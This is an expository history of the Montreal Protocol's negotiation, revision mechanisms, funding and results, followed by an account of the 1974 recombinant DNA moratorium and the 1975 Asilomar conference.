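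These estimates rested on very strong assumptions. EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer through 2165 and estimated that a 50 percent cut in CFCs would prevent nearly all of them. The present value of such distant benefits depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down future gains. A dollar of benefit a century away is worth about 14 cents today at a rate of 2 percent, but less than 1 cent at 5 percent. EPA used a relatively low rate, and Sunstein acknowledges that the agency may have wanted the agreement to look good. Still, EPA would have had to overstate the benefits of the United States acting alone by a factor of 65 before the costs exceeded them. Industry's own cost estimate did not change the result either, since the Alliance put the American cost of a freeze at $1 billion between 1988 and 2000.

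Sunstein concludes that American leaders supported the treaty because it served the national interest, and that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by polluting whatever the others do. This seems right for the United States. The table is weaker evidence about why officials acted, because many of them already favoured controls, and Sunstein cites an assessment that a rough comparison without numbers would have been enough. The figures probably helped most by weakening the case of opponents inside the administration, who had argued that the controls would cost too much.

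### What governments agreed in Montreal

More than sixty countries, over half of them developing, attended the final meeting, which opened on 8 September. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent, and Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway also supported strict controls. The European Community, with France, Italy and Britain leading the calls for caution, wanted a freeze. The two sides agreed on a 50 percent cut. Sunstein cites the historian Edward Parson's view that the most important reason the cut was so large was that a group of American officials pushed for an extreme opening position and then held it for months.

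The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, reproduced in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), covers five CFCs and three halons, related gases that contain bromine and were used mainly to fight fires. Article 2 sets the limits as percentages of each country's 1986 consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Article 5 allowed developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year to follow the same schedule ten years later, as long as they stayed below that level in the meantime.

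| Limit on CFC consumption | Most countries, from | Developing countries under Article 5, from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent of the baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 80 percent | July 1993 | July 2003 |
| 50 percent | July 1998 | July 2008 |

The developing countries' baseline was their average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. Most countries also had to freeze halon consumption at 1986 levels from 1992. Production limits were similar but allowed an extra 10 to 15 percent of 1986 output, partly so that factories could supply developing countries.

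Each gas counts in proportion to the harm it does to the ozone layer. A country multiplies the tonnes of each gas by that gas's ozone-depleting potential, which is 1.0 for CFC-12 and 0.8 for CFC-113, and adds up the results for all five CFCs. Five tonnes of CFC-113 count the same as four tonnes of CFC-12. This allowed a government to start with the uses that were cheapest to give up, instead of cutting every gas by the same share.

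The final cut, to 50 percent, would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. The parties also had to review the controls regularly, which let them tighten the limits later.

The grace period addressed a reasonable complaint from India and China, which pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 percent of the world's CFCs. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" and needed a "rich man's solution". But if developing countries stayed out of the protocol, CFC production could move there, and the cuts elsewhere would achieve little.

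Article 4 restricted trade with countries that did not join. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, parties had to ban imports of the listed gases from non-parties. They would then draw up a list of products containing the gases, such as refrigerators, and ban those imports too. They also had to consider extending the ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them, which could have included electronic circuit boards. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the gases to non-parties. Other parties could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption. A non-party could avoid the import bans by showing that it was complying with the controls.

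An oral history from ADST, which records the recollections of American diplomats, suggests that the office of the US Trade Representative helped make these rules. The American negotiator responsible for Articles 2, 4 and 5 recalled that the State Department paid for the trips because the trade office had no budget for environmental negotiations.

To take effect on 1 January 1989, the Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. The Vienna Convention also had to be in force. Small countries that already favoured controls therefore could not bring the treaty into force on their own, and no government would be required to make cuts while most of the market remained outside. Enough governments ratified the Protocol for it to take effect on schedule.

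### Why trade limits could make joining pay

Many countries stood to gain less than the United States. Each would benefit from other countries' cuts even if it made none, so it had reason to stay out of the treaty and keep using cheap CFCs. The economist Scott Barrett argues that trade limits changed these incentives. In Jehn's summary, a country outside the treaty lost access both to the chemicals and to members' markets for its products, and the pressure to join grew as the main producing countries signed up.

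A simple model with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a country trades with ten others, and its trade with each is worth 1 unit. Joining costs it 2 units, after allowing for the health benefits of its own cuts. Members and non-members do not trade with each other. The model leaves out the benefit from other countries' cuts because the country receives it whether or not it joins.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out | Gain from joining |
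|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| 3 | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| 6 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| 9 | −3 | −9 | +6 |
| 10 | −2 | −10 | +8 |

Without the trade limits, joining would always leave the country 2 units worse off, however many others had joined. With the limits, the country gains by joining once more than six others have joined. If k others have joined, the gain is 2k − 12, because each new member adds one unit to the loss from staying out and takes one unit off the loss from joining.

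The table has two stable outcomes, one where every country joins and one where none does. Trade limits alone cannot get a treaty started, since the first country to join would lose 12 units. The Montreal Protocol's conditions for entry into force reduced this risk by delaying the trade bans until countries with two-thirds of consumption had ratified. The United States could also help form the first group, since it expected to gain from making the cuts even if no other country did. Sunstein's point that the American government had no incentive to defect is therefore compatible with Barrett's argument, which matters most for countries less sure of gaining.

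The penalty is larger in the model than it was in the treaty. Article 4 restricted trade only in the listed gases and, eventually, in certain products, which the parties had not yet agreed on in 1987. Countries outside the treaty might have doubted that members would enforce the bans, since members would also lose some trade. But the narrow range of goods made the threat easier to believe, because enforcement would cost members little and their own manufacturers would face less competition from countries that still used CFCs.

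The threat of losing trade was weakest against a country that could make its own CFCs and exported few goods containing them. If such a country loses trade worth only half a unit with each of the others, it gains by joining only once more than seven of them have joined. If the trade is worth only a tenth of a unit, it never gains by joining. A large developing country building its own refrigerator industry might well have been in this position. The 1987 treaty offered it a ten-year delay and a promise to "facilitate" aid and access to substitutes, but did not commit any specific sum.

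## How the Montreal Protocol is assessed and revised

In 1987, governments agreed to a 50 percent cut, well short of the 85 percent that EPA officials thought necessary to stop chlorine from building up. But the negotiators made these first limits easy to revise. Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties (the member states and the European Union) to reassess the limits at least every four years, and Article 2(9) lets them tighten those limits without ratifying anything new.

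### From an assessment to a binding limit

At least a year before each assessment, the parties must convene panels of experts, which then have a year to report. *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a guide from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services the treaty, describes three standing panels: one on atmospheric science, one on the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and one on technology and economics.

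The parties set up the panels in 1989, and the panels have completed nine full assessments since 1991, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026). In the year after each assessment, the panels' chairs combine the findings into one report. The parties then choose the questions for the next assessment.

The tenth assessment is due at the end of 2026. Its scientific volume, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, has taken about two years to write. The schedule from NOAA, the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, called for rough drafts in April 2025, reviews by outside scientists that autumn and again in April 2026, and a meeting in Geneva in July to settle the executive summary. The parties will consider the results in 2027.

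A party that wants a different limit on a listed substance can propose an adjustment. The Secretariat must send the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus, and Article 2(9), as published by the Ozone Secretariat, allows a two-thirds vote only "as a last resort". The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, then notifies the parties of the decision. It takes effect six months after this notice unless the parties chose another date, according to the clause reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. A proposal can therefore become binding in a little over a year, even on a party that opposed it.

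The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments that the parties adopted at seven meetings, five between 1990 and 1999 and the others in 2007 and 2018. The parties have apparently never needed the two-thirds vote. In July 2026 two Eastern European countries wanted the same committee seat. According to the Secretariat's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), Megumi Seki, the head of the Secretariat, warned that a vote on the seat would be the first failure to reach consensus in the Protocol's 40-year history.

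### Who can block an adjustment

The voting rule probably matters even though nobody uses it, because delegates know it would apply if the talks failed. The 1987 rule required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* keeps the two-thirds requirement but replaces the consumption requirement with separate majorities of the developing countries voting and of the other countries voting.

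To see who gained, suppose 100 parties vote. Forty are developed countries with 85 percent of consumption, and 60 are developing countries with 15 percent. The ten largest consumers, all developed countries, account for 60 percent of the total.

| Parties in favour | 1987 rule | 1990 rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 developed and 27 developing | Passes | Fails, because most developing countries object |
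| All except the ten largest consumers | Fails, with only 40 percent of consumption | Passes |
| All 60 developing and the 10 smallest developed consumers | Fails, with under half of consumption | Fails, because most developed countries object |

The change took the veto away from a handful of large consumers and gave developing countries a collective veto. Without it, the countries that had used most of the CFCs could have imposed stricter limits on developing countries that joined the treaty. India and China had already objected that the original bargain was unfair, so the new veto presumably made joining easier to accept.

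### Adding new substances

An adjustment can change the limits only on substances the Protocol already lists. To add a substance, the parties need an amendment, which binds only those that ratify it. At their London meeting in 1990, the parties adjusted the limits on the original CFCs and halons and adopted an amendment that added ten more CFCs and two chlorinated solvents.

| Substances added in London | Limits, as a share of 1989 consumption | Zero from |
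|---|---|---|
| Other CFCs | 80 percent from 1993, 15 percent from 1997 | 2000 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 15 percent from 1995 | 2000 |
| Methyl chloroform | 100 percent from 1993, 70 percent from 1995, 30 percent from 2000 | 2005 |

Ratifying an amendment can take many years, whereas an adjustment binds all parties within months. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Ten years after the amendment's adoption, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

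The London Amendment also gave governments a commercial reason to ratify. Under its trade rules, a country that has not accepted the limits on a substance counts as a non-party for that substance, even if it belongs to the Protocol. A government that declined to ratify the limits on carbon tetrachloride, for example, could lose access to imports of it from countries that had ratified them. Trade restrictions therefore encouraged countries to accept later additions as well as to join the original treaty.

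### How the limits on CFCs tightened

The 1987 treaty would have halved developed countries' use of the main CFCs by mid-1998. In London in 1990 the parties replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had about ten years longer.

EPA's figure of 85 percent allows a rough estimate of what each step did. Suppose the world emits 100 units of CFCs a year. If an 85 percent cut would hold the amount in the air steady, natural processes must be removing about 15 units a year.

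| Policy, if every country followed it | Annual emissions | Annual change in the atmosphere |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 100 | +85 |
| 1987 terms, once fully in force | 50 | +35 |
| Complete phase-out | 0 | −15 |

The 1987 cut would have slowed the build-up by more than half, but CFCs would still have accumulated. After a phase-out, the amount in the air falls slowly. Moving the phase-out from 2000 to 1996 removed up to four more years of production in developed countries but did not change the eventual chlorine level. The calculation leaves out the extra time developing countries had and the gas that leaks from old refrigerators and foams long after production stops.

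The science panel's projections cover all the controlled gases and include bromine as well as chlorine. They show total chlorine and bromine still rising under the 1987 and London terms and falling only under the Copenhagen terms, which also brought new substances under control. So countries took five years after signing the treaty to adopt limits strong enough to reverse the damage.

In London, the parties stated that they were acting "on the basis of assessments made pursuant to Article 6", in a text reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission. The Ozone Trends Panel's findings and DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs, both from two years earlier, also influenced them. Article 2(9) let governments act quickly on the support for a phase-out, but it did not create that support.

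### Who sits on the panels

The technology panel has five committees, each responsible for a group of industries. Most of the panel's members also lead a committee, so the totals below overlap.

| Body, 2026 | Members | From developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Science panel (attendance at its review meeting) | 66 | 6 |
| Environmental effects panel | 32 | 6 |
| Technology and economics panel | 19 | 9 |
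| Foams committee | 17 | 7 |
| Fire suppression committee | 18 | 9 |
| Medical and chemicals committee | 36 | 14 |
| Methyl bromide committee | 14 | 7 |
| Refrigeration committee | 38 | 16 |

The technology panel and its committees aim to draw about half of their members from developing countries, and in 2026 they came fairly close. The share was much smaller on the other two panels. This expertise costs little because members volunteer. In 2025, travel for developing countries' experts and the cost of meetings came to about $340,000.

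Many of the people who know whether a substitute works are employees of companies that sell it or would have to buy it. The technology panel admits them but requires them to serve as individuals. Members accept no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups, and a current representative of a party cannot serve. Each year they disclose their relevant jobs, shares, patents and research funding, and they must report any change within 30 days. A member may withhold confidential business information, but must then stay out of all discussion of the topic.

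A financial interest might count as a conflict of interest, but a strong opinion does not, since the parties want members with different views. If discussion fails to resolve a case involving a member of the technology panel, the other members can exclude that person from part of the work by a three-quarters vote. On a panel of 19, this takes 14 of the other 18 members, so five can block it.

The rules reduce industry's influence but do not remove it. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer of cooling components, and Midea, a Chinese manufacturer of air conditioners, each hosted a meeting of the refrigeration committee in 2025 at no charge. A trade association for producers of foam ingredients hosted the foams committee in 2024. Free hosting is weak evidence of bias, but it shows how closely the committees work with the industries they assess. The committees also meet without observers, although their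 reports must include minority views and anyone may send comments.

The panel's terms of reference state that it "does not recommend policy" and bar it from judging national plans, though it may make technical recommendations when the parties ask for them. The terms give no reason for the ban on recommending policy, but it has two plausible advantages. Experts with jobs in industry do not decide how strict the rules should be, and governments can accept the panel's account of which substitutes exist without also accepting a timetable. The disadvantage is that the panel cannot say publicly that a limit is too weak, even if most of its members believe so.

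In practice, technical and policy advice are hard to separate. After a phase-out, a government can ask to keep using a substance for an "essential" purpose. It must show that the use is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and that no feasible alternative exists. A committee reviews the request and makes a recommendation, and the parties decide. Whether an alternative is affordable enough to count as feasible is partly a matter of judgement, and the committee makes much of that judgement.

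### Learning one industry at a time

Charles Sabel, a legal scholar, and David Victor, a political scientist, argue that this kind of work made the treaty succeed. In their account, nobody knew in 1987 how each industry would manage without CFCs. Engineers, companies and officials worked out the answers sector by sector, and the parties tightened the limits as solutions appeared.

Governments submit requests for exemptions in January, the committees normally report in time for the midyear meeting, and the parties decide near the end of the year. A user with no substitute can get more time without delaying everyone else, and the committee can check later whether one has become available. Asthma inhalers, which American agencies exempted from the spray-can ban in 1978, were still on the technology panel's agenda in 2026, when parties discussed propellants that would do less damage to the climate.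 Halon 1301, which aircraft still carry to put out fires, was also on the agenda.

But the same history is also evidence that binding deadlines matter. As DuPont's abandoned search for substitutes had shown, companies had little reason to share what they knew or pay for research until they expected to lose CFCs. The exemptions probably made strict deadlines easier for governments to accept, and the deadlines gave companies a reason to find ways to do without the exemptions.

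Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) show both the value and the limits of this learning. They destroy less ozone than CFCs and could replace them in many uses, so in London the parties called them "transitional" and required only that governments report data on them. The parties later set limits on HCFCs, and a 2007 adjustment brought the main phase-out dates forward by ten years, to 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones, with small allowances for servicing old equipment. Many users moved to HFCs, and the Kigali Amendment now commits countries to cut those too. The parties had to replace some substitutes twice, which would have been much harder under a treaty with fixed limits.

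### Paying for developing countries to comply

The London Amendment replaced the 1987 treaty's open-ended promise of aid with the Multilateral Fund. The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of doing without the controlled substances. For example, if a new refrigerator factory would cost $10 million with CFCs and $12 million without them, the incremental cost is $2 million. Contributions to the fund must come on top of other aid.

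The amendment also acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this money and on access to technology. If a developing country has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because the support is inadequate, it can notify the Secretariat. The other parties must then meet to consider the matter before they can begin non-compliance proceedings against it. This gives developing countries some leverage over the donors, who could otherwise demand cuts without providing enough money for them.

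Donors refill the Fund every three years. The technology panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, made up of $360 million in new money and $335 million carried over from earlier years. The total is 28 percent less than the record $965 million for 2024 to 2026 (KT Press, *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions*, 2026).

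The agreed sum covers 41 to 57 percent of the estimate, although the true gap could be smaller or larger. The panel's task force assumed that every party would ratify the Kigali Amendment by the end of 2029 and so qualify for money under it. One of the task force's chairs conceded that this might be too optimistic, in which case less money would be needed. But the estimate left out project management costs, and another chair warned that its funding levels would not be enough for countries that use small amounts of the gases. An earlier allAfrica article puts the need at a further $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion in 2030 to 2032, so work that countries postpone now would fall in another expensive period.

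### The recovery of the ozone layer

The parties have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. Chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued, according to Down To Earth's *Earth’s protective layer on track to return to 1980s levels by mid-century* (2025). Antarctic ozone would therefore recover about 70 years after the 1996 phase-out.

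The Antarctic ozone hole was larger in 2026 than in 2025, but this is not evidence of a setback, because chlorine levels change far too little in one year to explain the difference. The 2026 hole reached 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September, and its average area over the peak weeks was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992.

Weather explains the size of the 2026 ozone hole. Each winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates cold air over Antarctica. Clouds form in the cold, and reactions on their particles turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring. Large atmospheric waves from lower altitudes usually disturb the vortex, but a NOAA scientist explained in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that these waves were unusually weak in August and September 2026.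 The cold air therefore lasted longer and covered a larger area.

The hole was also shallower than other large ones. Ozone above the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units, compared with a record low of 92 in October 2006. (One hundred Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick.) By mid-September the total mass of missing ozone was close to average, according to Down To Earth's *Ozone hole reaches notable threshold early again* (2026).

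Paul Newman, who leads NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak. Fakti's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size* (2026), whose title is wrong about the record, gives 3.5 million square kilometres as the effect of having no international restrictions. That figure falls within Newman's range and is probably based on the same comparison. It understates the treaty's effect, because the treaty had already been limiting chlorine for more than a decade by 2000.

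To estimate the treaty's full effect, scientists have to model a world in which CFC use kept growing, as EPA did before the treaty was signed. In 2009 Newman and colleagues used a newer model, with production growing by 3 percent a year, and found that about two-thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065. Like EPA, they assumed that nobody would intervene as the damage grew, which is unlikely. Some countries would surely have cut their own use, but EPA's figures for the United States suggest that this would mostly have postponed the loss, so the treaty still deserves much of the credit.

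CFCs are also greenhouse gases, so the original controls may avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, according to an estimate reported by IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations.

### Emissions that the limits miss

The Protocol's limits apply to production and consumption as governments report them, but ozone depletion depends on how much gas reaches the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, one of the two gases in Molina and Rowland's original warning, had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. Researchers later used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and investigators found manufacturers there illegally using the gas to make insulating foam. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities tightened enforcement.

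Scientists found the violation without help from the country responsible, which is reassuring. But they could locate the source only because monitoring stations happened to be downwind of it, and large parts of the world have no such stations. By July 2026 the Secretariat and its advisers had identified suitable sites for some new stations and begun talking to the countries concerned.

Another gap is legal, because the London Amendment excludes from "production" any amount that a factory uses entirely as feedstock, the raw material for another chemical. This made sense when negotiators expected manufacturing to consume nearly all of the substance. But some escapes during production, transport and use, and the total grows as the chemical industry does. If factories used 100,000 tonnes as feedstock and lost 2 percent, for example, 2,000 tonnes would reach the air without counting towards any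 country's limit. Governments must report feedstock use but don't have to limit it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that a group of parties discussing feedstock failed to reach agreement in November 2025.

Factory emissions are also hard to account for under the Kigali Amendment. The science and technology panels found a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that governments report and those that atmospheric measurements imply. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate about 14,800 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

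The Protocol does not control nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming. One delegate told the July 2026 meeting that nitrous oxide emissions now do as much damage to ozone as those of all the controlled substances combined. He asked only that the panels study these emissions and ways to reduce them. Farmers have no direct substitute for nitrogen fertiliser, and farms far outnumber the companies that made CFCs, so the methods that worked on DuPont and its competitors would be hard to repeat.

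The system that produces the assessments is also short of money. A trust fund separate from the Multilateral Fund pays for the Secretariat and the parties' meetings, with a budget of $5.9 million for 2026. If the parties pay only 75 percent of their contributions and spending continues at 85 percent of budget, the Secretariat expects its cash to fall below the required reserve by 2031, leaving it unable to operate. One option it has offered is holding the parties' decision-making meetings every two years instead of every year. The four-year assessments would continue, but a proposal that just missed one meeting would wait two years for the next.

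## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the 1975 Asilomar conference

The biologists who paused some of their own experiments in 1974 had much less evidence than the governments that signed the Montreal Protocol. They were also worried about bacteria that could multiply on their own after escaping, whereas CFC emissions stop growing when factories close.

### Berg's tumour virus experiment

Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the controversy to the work of Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford in December 1970. Mertz studied SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals. She planned to attach its genes to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their main chromosome, and put the combined DNA into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacteria would then produce many copies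 of the viral genes, which she could use to study how the virus causes cancer.

In the summer of 1971 Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. If the altered bacteria escaped and colonised people, they might spread cancer-causing genes through the population. Pollack telephoned Berg and urged him to abandon the experiment. Berg was annoyed and saw no real danger at first, but he consulted colleagues, and most opposed going ahead. That winter he suspended the work. His laboratory had already joined SV40 to a plasmid in a test tube, but nobody there put the molecule into a living cell.

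Ordinary laboratories contained microbes poorly. When Berg later had his staff tested, all of them had antibodies to SV40, which meant they had been exposed to it, although none had fallen ill. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes biochemists who had moved into the field without training in handling microbes, and who sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth and poured bacterial cultures down the sink.

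### The letters of 1973 and 1974

Joining DNA was difficult in 1971, but in June 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis, also at Stanford, worked out a much simpler method. The enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs and leaves a short single strand at each end. All of these "sticky" ends match, so a piece of DNA cut from one species will pair with a piece cut from any other, and a second enzyme seals the join. Mertz used the method to link SV40 to a plasmid again, then destroyed the product because of the possible hazard.

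In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, put the result into *E. coli*, and found that the bacteria copied it. Boyer announced this in June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. The audience members were excited but worried. They voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and by a smaller majority to make the request public. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published the request as a letter in *Science* that September.

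The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. John Morrow, another of his students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria. The bacteria copied the DNA and transcribed it into RNA, the first step in using a gene. Bacteria could now apparently carry genes from any animal. Other researchers were writing to ask for plasmids, and according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some planned the tumour virus experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. The committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974 and decided to ask for a pause.

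*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It distinguished experiments that scientists should postpone from those that only required careful thought beforehand.

| Experiment | Request |
|---|---|
| Type 1: making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they do not already carry, or new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics | Defer |
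| Type 2: linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself | Defer |
| Linking other animal DNA to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria | Weigh carefully |

Animal DNA was on the list because it often contains sequences resembling those of tumour viruses, so a researcher might copy a dangerous gene without knowing it. The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signers also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

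Eleven people signed: Berg, Davis, Cohen, Boyer, David Baltimore, David Hogness, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, James Watson, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder. Several of them had developed the technique and were among those with the most to lose from a pause. The response came ten months after Singer and Söll published their warning.

### Why scientists complied

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Grace agrees, relying largely on statements by Berg and Singer, who helped bring about the pause. No violation is known, but nobody inspected laboratories. The claim is still probably close to the truth, because scientists gain little from an experiment they don't publish, and publishing would have revealed the violation.

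The moratorium was helped by the small number of laboratories leading the work. The technique was simple enough that Berg later compared it to a high school experiment, and he remembered the reagents as commercially available. But Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, and Cohen had the most useful plasmid, so many new researchers would have had to ask a signer for materials. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, thinks the field's small size made a voluntary agreement easier, and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make one harder today.

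Institutions also supported the request. The Academy sponsored the committee, and *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal all published the letter. When Berg announced the pause to the press on 18 July, the director of NIH promised prompt action on the recommendations. NIH did not enforce the moratorium, but it paid for most of the research, so grant applicants were presumably reluctant to defy a request it had welcomed.

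Signers of the letter had also told colleagues about its recommendations before it appeared. Nathans presented them at a workshop in Belgium in May 1974, and Baltimore did the same at Cold Spring Harbor soon afterwards (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). Many of the people most likely to do the experiments therefore heard the reasons for the recommendations from someone they knew.

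Above all, the committee asked for little in its letter. It kept the list of deferred experiments short, partly to make it more acceptable, and most work on bacterial genes could continue. The pause began in July 1974, and the meeting to reconsider it ended seven months later, in February 1975. A scientist who thought the fears exaggerated could wait that long without giving up a career. The moratorium's short duration also limits what we can learn from it about longer ones, since scientists would have been more tempted to break it as the technique spread.

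Some Europeans were suspicious even of a short pause. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled a colleague's complaint that the Americans were creating a "closed shop". In the colleague's view, they had obtained the first interesting results and would probably keep exploring them while discouraging everyone else from starting. The letter applied to its signers too, but a pause on selected experiments tends to preserve the lead of those who already know the technique. Berg responded by including Europeans in planning the international meeting, and Western European governments contributed about $6,000 towards their scientists' travel.

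### The meeting at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast, where Berg had held a smaller meeting on tumour viruses two years earlier. About 150 people attended, almost a third of them from outside the United States. The organisers were Berg, Baltimore, Singer, Roblin and Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England. They also invited lawyers, ethicists and about fifteen journalists, and a few companies sent representatives, including the insulin manufacturer Eli Lilly.

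The participants had almost no data to help them decide whether to end the pause, and on what conditions. Bernard Davis of Harvard had argued in a letter to Berg that bacteria in the gut pick up foreign DNA all the time. He reasoned that any new combination that gave them an advantage would already be widespread, so only laboratory workers were at risk. This argument works well for combinations that have had many chances to arise in nature, but less well for genes that bacteria rarely encounter.

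Other scientists reasoned from scenarios. One proposal was to give *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose, which might eventually let people get more calories from fibrous plants. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss pointed out that if such bacteria settled in the gut, they might break down the fibre that keeps the bowel healthy and cause more cancer. Nobody had an experiment that could show how likely this was. The discussion required knowledge of bacteria, viruses and epidemics, and few participants had expertise in all three.

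Participants also disagreed about whether anyone should restrict research at all. A minority considered free inquiry an absolute right, and Watson had turned against the moratorium he had signed. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack later admitted that he was free to worry about the SV40 experiment because his career did not depend on the technique.

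The lawyers spoke on the last evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for a place on the programme, explained what scientists and their institutions might owe if the research hurt someone. The lawyers told Watson that an accident could lead to the closure of Cold Spring Harbor, which he ran. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) includes a first-hand account by one of the few non-scientists present, whose task was to explain how severely society would punish the escape of a dangerous organism. Berg remembered some of the scientists turning pale. He thought the session changed the outcome, because people who had wanted to carry on now agreed that the meeting had to recommend something. Learning that they might be liable for an accident may have persuaded them even if they thought the research no more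 dangerous than before.

The organisers drafted a statement but planned to avoid a vote because they expected to lose one. Brenner asked for a vote anyway, and no more than five or six people opposed any part of the text. Cohen recalled that he, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against. He compared the proceedings to a "witch hunt" and said people who disagreed were afraid to speak. A show of hands in front of senior colleagues is a poor test of private opinion. The organisers also kept editing the text afterwards, and some participants complained that it was not what they had approved. Still, the majority was so large that intimidation is unlikely to explain all of it.

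### Matching containment to risk

The participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the rule that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It defined four levels of containment, each adding precautions to those of the level below.

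| Level of risk | Main precautions added in the laboratory | Bacteria and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection | Existing ones |
| Low | No mouth pipetting; entry for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | Gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure kept below that outside | Ones much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
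| High | Airlocks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested ones that can grow only in the laboratory |

Biological containment means weakening both the bacterium that receives the new DNA and the vector, which is the plasmid or virus that carries the DNA into it. Berg and colleagues considered this the most important contribution to safety. A weakened bacterium might, for example, lack a gene for making some nutrient, so that it starves unless a scientist supplies the nutrient. A weakened vector cannot move by itself into other bacteria, which matters because a dying bacterium might otherwise pass its new genes to a healthy one.

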